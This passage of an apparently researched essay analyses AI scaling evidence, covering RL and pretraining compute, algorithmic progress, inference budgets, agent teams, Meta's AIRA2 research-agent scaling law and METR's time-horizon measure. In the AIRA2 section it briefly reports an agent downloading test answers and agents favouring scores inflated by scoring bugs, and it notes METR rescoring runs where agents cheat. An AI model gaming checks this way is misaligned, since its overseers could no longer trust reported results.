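Ord estimated that the increase in each row brings roughly the same benefit, but the last requires far more compute than the first. In November 2025, he estimated that developers had already raised RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord expected RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which developers could scale only inference compute.

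Figures from inside the companies confirm that the early gains were large. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to data that OpenAI released the month before, discusses pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the loss of four OpenAI models next to their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of general capability estimated from many benchmarks.

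| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These scores don't separate the effect of RL training from that of the longer reasoning it makes possible. Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributes most of the gain to longer reasoning.

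### Did the gains run out?

Ord's ratio describes the methods that OpenAI used in 2024 and 2025, and companies have a strong incentive to find better ones. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that better methods were possible, because changes to the training recipe affected both the performance ceiling and the speed of training. A method that needed a tenth of the compute for the same result would let a company reach one more row of the table without spending more.

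If RL had given a one-off boost, progress should have sped up and then slowed again. It did speed up in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the best ECI score then grew almost twice as fast as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's models account for this acceleration. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled only in late 2025.

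nostalgebraist suggests that both may be the same event, the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. In both cases the trend was roughly straight before and after the break. So there was an acceleration, as Ord's account implies, but no sign yet of the slowdown that should follow. This does not refute him, since more inference compute or better pretraining could have taken over as the cheap RL gains ended.

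Pretraining progress has sped up, although Ord had assumed that it had stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a sharp change in data published by OpenAI. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, so some of the change may reflect more or better code in the training data rather than a general improvement, though that would still be useful for coding agents. The speedup also means that by 2026 inference was not the only remaining way to turn compute into better models.

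### From mathematics to agents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems rather than agent tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and some programming problems, and left agentic interaction and training over several turns to future work. Tan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained only on mathematics. Ord's slopes come from AIME, a mathematics competition. His comparison of GPT-5 with o3 includes SWE-bench, but it compares two finished models, and OpenAI has not published a training curve for agent tasks.

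The results on mathematics may overstate what agents would gain from more training compute. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times just by generating tokens, which is why Cheng and colleagues count compute in attempts. An agent also needs a working environment, such as a codebase or a website, which has to run during every attempt and be reset afterwards. An attempt can take a hundred turns, and many useful tasks can't be checked automatically. On the other hand, agents may start further below their maximum performance than models that solve competition problems, which would leave more room for early gains from little compute.

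A study of agentic pretraining provides more direct evidence. In this approach, developers continue next-token training on examples of planning and tool use, so that a model learns how agents behave before RL begins. Scores on agent tasks rose from 20.4% with 1 billion parameters to 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion. That is about 6 percentage points for each doubling of model size, with little sign of levelling off. But three points are too few to distinguish a straight line from the middle of an S-curve, where a score near 50% would probably lie. A larger model also uses more compute for every token it writes, so the gain doesn't come from training compute alone.

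Developers can also train agents in more environments or more varied ones. The S-curve has no term for this because it assumes fixed training data. Cheng and colleagues' explanation of why extra attempts stop helping suggests that new environments would raise the ceiling. Tan and colleagues found that repeated problems work nearly as well as new ones, which suggests otherwise, but their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. An agent that has to work in unfamiliar software may benefit much more from variety.

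### Compute or better methods?

Even a perfect scaling law for compute would miss some progress, because developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Researchers usually call it algorithmic progress, although better data may contribute more than better algorithms.

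Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its size with the method behind the ECI. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Then they related capability $C_m$ to training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe shows $k$, the gain from compute alone. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, $k$ averaged 0.168. The term $b$, which covers everything compute does not explain, rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

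The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They would have gained about 0.3 units with constant training compute, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress. This estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family supplies $k$, and on statistical error, the yearly saving in compute is between 1-fold and 50-fold. Better methods could therefore contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units, which is between less than a fifth and nine tenths of the progress. The estimate also counts only training compute, so if newer models reason for longer during a test, it attributes the benefit to better methods.

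Other estimates differ just as widely. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the combined reduction is 44-fold in six years, or less than 2-fold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* analyzes how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Despite the title, its overall estimate for the following year is a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

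These studies don't measure quite the same thing. Patel and Han's figure covers pretraining but not RL, and their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of what leading models needed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little at small scale and become more valuable as training runs grow. In his made-up example, a design saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. In such cases there is no single way to divide the gains between compute and methods, because the method's value depends on the compute.

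Kaplan, who had access to data that outsiders lack, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that this total includes RL. A reply to the post notes that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

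Ord puts the pretraining of a leading model at around $10^{25}$ operations. If Anthropic's models were similar, a total below $10^{26}$ means RL used at most about ten times as much compute as pretraining. These models therefore stayed within the range that Ord considered affordable, yet their capabilities kept growing. He was right that companies would not increase RL compute another million-fold, but they had less need to because each operation achieved more. A forecast based on compute alone would not have accounted for this.

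Better methods are not free of compute either. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same chips as everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37% if the number of researchers stays the same. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the discovery of better methods even if no company wanted a larger training run.

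## Experiments on inference compute and teams of agents

Ord expected that once the easy gains from RL ran out, companies would be able to scale only inference compute. An agent can use more of it by reasoning for longer before each action, taking more steps, attempting the same task several times, or sharing the task with other agents. Experiments have found steady gains from some of these methods and large losses from others, so forecasters have to specify which one they are relying on.

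### Longer reasoning

The gains from longer reasoning tend to run out quickly. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a web-browsing agent succeeded on about 24.3% of tasks with a limit of 256 thinking tokens and on 32.5% with 8,192, but on only about 26% with 16,384. Raising the limit from 256 to 8,192 tokens also increased the average wait from 6.5 to 19 seconds. In *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), gains also levelled off for a coding agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved 67.3% of the issues in part of SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 8,000 thinking tokens, 68.4% with 16,000 and 68.7% with 32,000.

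A limit on a model's output sharply reduces performance when a problem needs more reasoning than the limit allows. On the planning puzzles in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest solution. It found the best plan until the reasoning it needed came close to its maximum output, and then it failed completely.

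### Larger budgets for a single agent

The number of tokens an agent processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because the scaffold sends the whole transcript back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps processes about 5 million tokens and a run of 200 steps about 20 million. Screenshots add further tokens for agents that operate a desktop. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats the step limit (15, 50 or 100) and the number of past screenshots in the prompt (none to eight) as separate sources of token use.

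The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run the broadest experiments on such budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold, which condensed long transcripts. Each run could use up to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote.

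They plotted the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by each point in the budget. The table shows how much the models gained beyond the largest budget testers usually allow. A curve counts as level if ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point at the rate of its last doubling.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Extra gain (points) | Curve at the largest budget |
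|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Level for some models |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Rising for all six |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Level for the two oldest, mostly rising for the others |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Level for most models |
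| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Level for all six |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small mostly because the usual budgets there are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

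Cybersecurity tasks show the steadiest gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that every doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models on two long simulated attacks. McFadyen and colleagues' data cover five models on one such attack, with up to 100 million tokens. Three of the models were still improving at that limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the much stronger Mythos Preview at a high one.

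Models have only recently become able to use a large budget well, and AISI dates the change to November 2025. Earlier models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. For most of 2025, long runs did not make up for weak models, at least in cybersecurity. AISI also cautions that METR's results suggest the gains from larger budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

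### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Five attempts would raise a 30% success rate to 83%. The real gain is smaller, because agents fail some tasks every time.

To benefit from repeated attempts, an agent also needs a way to recognise the successful one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within a run and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, perhaps because a coding agent can learn a lot by running its code.

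Even the gains without feedback are partly an artefact of the scoring, which gave credit if any submission was correct. A user who asks for one answer can't benefit from a correct one that the model later replaced. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, however, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

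Whether to use a budget for one long run or several short ones depends on the task. Separate attempts helped most on the medical and expert questions, where the model loses little by starting over, and least on tasks where the agent builds up files and other work as it goes.

### Teams with the same budget

A team of agents can divide a task as well as repeat it. To find out when this helps, Kim and colleagues compared five ways of organising the work, which they call architectures:

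- A single agent does everything.
- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the task among three agents and checks their work.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents also exchange messages directly.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of the nine on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every system had the same tools, prompts and average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The percentages in the table are changes relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

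| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

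Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was close to zero. The bug-fixing and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, with a typical margin of error of 20 percentage points for each configuration, so small differences there may be due to chance.

The logs help explain the best and worst results. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In PlanCraft, where the task is to make objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the wall. The coordinator split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the first two didn't need a separate agent.

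Such coordination leaves fewer tokens for each turn when the total budget is fixed. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3. With 4,800 tokens for the whole task, the single agent had about 670 tokens of reasoning per turn and the hybrid team had 108. The budget was far smaller than the millions of tokens in AISI's runs, so some of the losses might shrink or disappear with a larger one.

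Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive this threshold from a regression in which the benefit of adding agents falls as the single-agent success rate rises. The threshold correctly classified about 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on bug-fixing and command-line tasks. But on office tasks, where single agents already scored 62.9%, debating teams did better. The fall in benefit is also not statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, but 45% is only a rough guide to when adding agents stops helping.

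Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams, which have no central check, amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralized teams 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how often teams fail. On average, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% and centralized teams on 53.7%. Independent teams therefore failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents. Error amplification on its own did not predict success once the regression controlled for the other measures.

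### What the formula can predict

The regression behind the threshold estimates a system's success rate from 19 terms covering the model's capability, the task, the number of agents and their communication. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it accounts for 37.3% of the variance in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. Its typical error is only about 21% smaller than that from always guessing the average, since $\sqrt{1-0.373} \approx 0.79$. General capability, the number of tools and the number of agents alone give an $R^2$ of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of communication add very little.

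The formula is much better at ranking architectures than at predicting their success rates. It identified the best of the five in 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 54% for a rule based only on the model's capability and 20% for random choice. An error that shifts every predicted success rate on a benchmark by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

But the configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, so that number alone can partly identify the benchmark in the formula. Predictions of success rates became unreliable when the researchers left out a whole benchmark.

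The formula also predicted poorly for newer models. For web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted each time that a hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams succeeded between 39% and 44% of the time, and a centralized or decentralized team did best in all three cases. A company could use the formula to choose a team for familiar work with familiar models, but it is a poor basis for predicting how well next year's agents will do, or even how to organize them.

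### A scaling law for research agents

More agents brought much steadier gains in AIRA2, a system from Meta that designs and trains machine-learning models. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 past competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent has its own GPU. A central program keeps a collection of solutions and, whenever an agent is free, gives it one good solution to improve or two to combine. The program then scores the result on data whose correct answers the agent can't see. The agents don't debate or wait for one another.

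The measure of performance $P$ is the percentile rank, roughly the percentage of competition entries that the system beats. For $N$ agents running for $t$ hours, the fitted law is

$$P = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

With the Gemini 3.0 Pro model, the fit gives $\alpha = 0.973$, $\gamma = 2.631$ and $\beta = 4.854$. These values match the results if the logarithms are to base 10. For eight agents and 24 hours:

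$$g = 0.973 \times \log_{10}(64.1) \times \log_{10}(39.8) \approx 0.973 \times 1.807 \times 1.600 \approx 2.81$$

$$P = 100 \times \frac{2.81}{3.81} \approx 73.8$$

The system actually reached 71.8. Other combinations are about as close:

| Agents | Hours | GPU-hours | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
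| 8 | 72 | 576 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

For a budget of $C$ GPU-hours, the best number of agents is about $\sqrt{\gamma C/\beta}$. With 24 GPU-hours, this means running four agents for six hours each, which gives a predicted rank of 61.0, slightly better than the first two rows. When the budget doubles, the number of agents and the running time should each grow by a factor of about 1.4.

The law fits the data very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula that approaches 100 with enough agents or enough time, so the fit can't show whether the real system has a lower ceiling. Even without a lower ceiling, progress is slow. With the best split at each budget, a tenfold increase from 576 to 5,760 GPU-hours would raise the predicted rank from 78.5 to 85.2.

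A better model helped more than a longer run. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the 24-hour result from 71.8 to 81.5, whereas tripling the time with the old model raised it only to 76.0. The researchers kept the old $\beta$, refitted the other two values on runs with one or two agents, and predicted the new model's results with eight agents to within 3.6 points on average. The errors were larger at the start, and at three hours the refitted law gives about 62, but the system had reached 71.7. The law is useful for planning runs with a given model, but it doesn't predict how much the next model will improve the results.

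The gains also depended on sharing and checking results. When eight agents worked on separate solutions from scratch, the best solution scored only 65.2 after 72 hours, about the same as a single agent that built on its earlier solutions (63.5). When the agents scored their own work, the result stayed at about 56 between 24 and 72 hours. They sometimes selected a solution because a lucky split of the data or a bug in the scoring code had raised its score.

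Hidden scores don't prevent every shortcut. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 other research tasks, but an audit found problems with five of them. In one case, an agent had downloaded the test answers. A longer search gives agents more chances to find such shortcuts as well as better solutions.

### When a fixed budget favours a team

AIRA2's law always predicts a gain from adding another agent, but many of Kim and colleagues' teams did worse than one agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) offers a theory that allows for both gains and losses. In this theory, agents answer a yes-or-no question in groups of $b$, each group takes a majority vote, and the winning answers go into another round of voting. The theory tracks the agents' edge over chance, which is 0.10 for an agent that is right 55% of the time.

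While the edge is small, each round of voting multiplies it by

$$G = q\,[\rho + (1-\rho)f]$$

Here $q$ is the reliability of the messages, $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and $f$ is the gain from a vote among independent agents, which is 1.875 for groups of five. If $G$ is below 1, every round makes the answer worse. If $G$ is above 1, the edge grows with the number of agents as $N^s$, where $s = \ln G/\ln b$. A single agent's edge grows with its compute as $x^a$. For the same budget, a team in the growth phase outperforms a single agent if $s > a$.

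Suppose that messages are 90% reliable and errors have a correlation of 0.2. Then $G = 0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 1.875) = 1.53$, and 25 agents voting in two rounds multiply the edge by $1.53^2$, or 2.3. If $a$ is 0.2, a single agent with 25 times the compute multiplies its edge by only $25^{0.2}$, or 1.9, so the team does better if messages use little compute. At a correlation of 0.6, the team's factor falls to 1.5 and the single agent does better. If message reliability also drops to 70%, $G$ is below 1 and voting loses information.

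Copies of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes, which limits how much voting can help. Even with independent errors and perfect messages, $s$ stays below 0.5, so a team can't beat a single agent whose edge grows at least as fast as the square root of its compute.

AIRA2 avoids much of this problem because its central program scores every solution instead of relying on a vote, so one agent with a good idea can prevail over seven with the same bad one. Most office tasks have no such score. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, and AIRA2's law comes from one system on one benchmark, so neither gives a reliable number for a general office agent. They do suggest that a team needs either a way to recognise good work or members whose mistakes differ.

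### The price of a successful run

AISI used 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks to estimate how token use grows with task length. For each task, it took the cheapest successful run by any agent. The number of tokens grew as a power of the time a skilled human needs, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes about five to ten times as many tokens. Human wages for a task grow in proportion to its length, so on this measure agents would keep their cost advantage on long tasks.

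A customer also has to pay for the failures, however:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average cost of an attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a success on an eight-hour task would cost about 50 to 90 times as much as one on a one-hour task, whereas a human would be paid eight times as much. Measured success rates fall more slowly than this model predicts, so the actual increase in the agent's cost per success should be smaller.

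AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the token limit increases. Very low limits waste money because almost every run fails, and very high ones let the agent keep spending after a mistake it can't repair. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take on average 40 million tokens at the low limit and 167 million at the high one. The larger budget would still be worth paying for on tasks that short runs never solve.

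With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that price, a company could afford quite a few failed attempts at a task that would take an expert several hours.

Such budgets also lengthen measured time horizons. When AISI raised the token limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend across models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, so forecasters who compare horizons need to know how many tokens each agent was allowed.

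Using more tokens to extend an agent's time horizon can be useful in a product if the agent can check its own work. A coding agent can run tests for hours and return only when they pass, and the customer pays a few dollars more. For a market analysis or a legal memo, the extra tokens may produce a better draft, but an employee still has to check it, and the cost of checking doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper.

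## The time-horizon trend

Bigger token budgets and larger teams are worth paying for only if agents complete more work as a result. Forecasters usually track this with METR's time horizon, which puts models as different as GPT-2 in 2019 and the agents of late 2026 on one scale.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure when AI abilities were clearly growing fast but models still couldn't reliably handle fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR's explanation was that agents often had the skills for individual steps but struggled to string many together, so it chose task length as its measure.

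The original task set, TH1, contains 170 tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are the eight-hour problems from RE-Bench, and the remaining 66 are single steps that take at most 30 seconds. A program scores every task. The table gives five examples.

| Task | Time for a human expert |
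|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics chip, aiming for a 30-fold speedup | 8 hours |

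METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. This leaves out many attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, where people succeeded in only 286 of 558. For the 21 tasks without human times, METR used its researchers' estimates.

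Then the agent attempts the same tasks. METR first tries out scaffolds and prompts on a small separate set, then runs the agent independently on each test task, about eight times in the original study and six today. Every run has a limit on tokens and time. A run counts as a success if it passes the automatic check or, on tasks with a graded score, reaches a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers look at runs that may have involved cheating and rescore them if necessary. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

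Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, on which the predicted success rate falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $t$ is the length of the task in human time. The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent. When $t = h$, the success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Setting $p$ to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

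$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope $\beta$ of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter as long. On the curve, its chance of success is 20% for a four-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour one. With this slope, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures).

A large group of similar tasks could dominate the fit, so METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine tasks in one family then count as much as three unrelated ones. The current set has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To estimate the uncertainty, METR resamples families, tasks and runs from its data 10,000 times and repeats the calculation each time.

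### What a two-hour horizon means

An agent's time horizon describes how difficult a task it can manage, and is a poor guide to how long someone can leave it running. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

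METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can do every two-hour job, or half of all jobs. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can handle two-hour programming tasks might manage only tasks of a minute or so in another field.

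The human in the comparison is also new to the project, more like a freelance contractor than an experienced employee. METR once had both contractors and its own maintainers make changes to its code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. At those ratios, a maintainer would need only 7 to 24 minutes for a task that takes a contractor two hours. A company that takes "two hours" to mean two hours of its own engineers' time will therefore greatly overestimate what agents can do.

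Finally, a long task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### Seven months per doubling

METR published its first trend in March 2025, two months after Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce. On TH1, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR obtains the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, which amounts to

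$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{d/D}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon at the start, $d$ is the number of days since then and $D$ is the doubling time. A later version of the study, which includes OpenAI's o3, gives 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

The endpoints give a rough check on the fitted trend. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. That is nearly 12 doublings in just over six years, or one every 6.3 months. That rate is slightly faster than the trend because o3 lies above the line, which METR took as a sign that progress might have sped up since 2024.

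The growth rate depends little on the choice of a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, but they doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizons. METR also compared its exponential trend with a linear and a hyperbolic one, and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a sensible reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

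METR has more confidence in the doubling time than in the horizon of any one model, because most errors affect all models alike. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every horizon is too long by a similar factor and the doubling time stays about the same. An analysis from outside METR, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. Allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but individual horizons were less robust.

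To find out what had improved, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by the main reason for failure. The GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 runs, while o1 did so in only two. This fits the theory that agents can complete longer tasks when they are better at repairing their mistakes. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for the GPT-4 model. However, o1 succeeded on more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones and the two samples aren't directly comparable.

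If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The trend also implied that agents at the end of 2025 would succeed half the time on programming tasks of two to three hours. That would be a large improvement in one year, but still far short of a virtual employee who can take over a job.

### New tasks, new doubling times

By the end of 2025, the best models were completing most of TH1, and METR needed more long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a larger set of 228 tasks, called TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could easily trick the scoring. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

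The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The upper end of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this had only a small effect on the results.

METR measured 14 models again. It couldn't easily do so for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new long-run trend combines their old values with the new values for later models. Its doubling time is 196 days, the same as on TH1 with the models available by then. The recent trend is faster on the new tasks than on the old ones. Measured from 2023, the doubling time is 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161) instead of 165, and measured from 2024, it is 89 days instead of 109.

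The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 changes the measured trend even for the same models. Under TH1, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 138 minutes. Under TH1.1, their horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes. The ratio between them therefore grows from 26 to 61, which shortens the doubling time over the 877 days between their releases from 188 days to 148. METR believes that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so anyone comparing doubling times from different years has to check which tasks they are based on.

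### What the trend implied for 2025

The three doubling times on TH1.1 sound fairly similar, but they lead to very different forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. With the long-run doubling time, its expected horizon is

$$60 \times 2^{273/196} \approx 60 \times 2.6 \approx 160 \text{ minutes}$$

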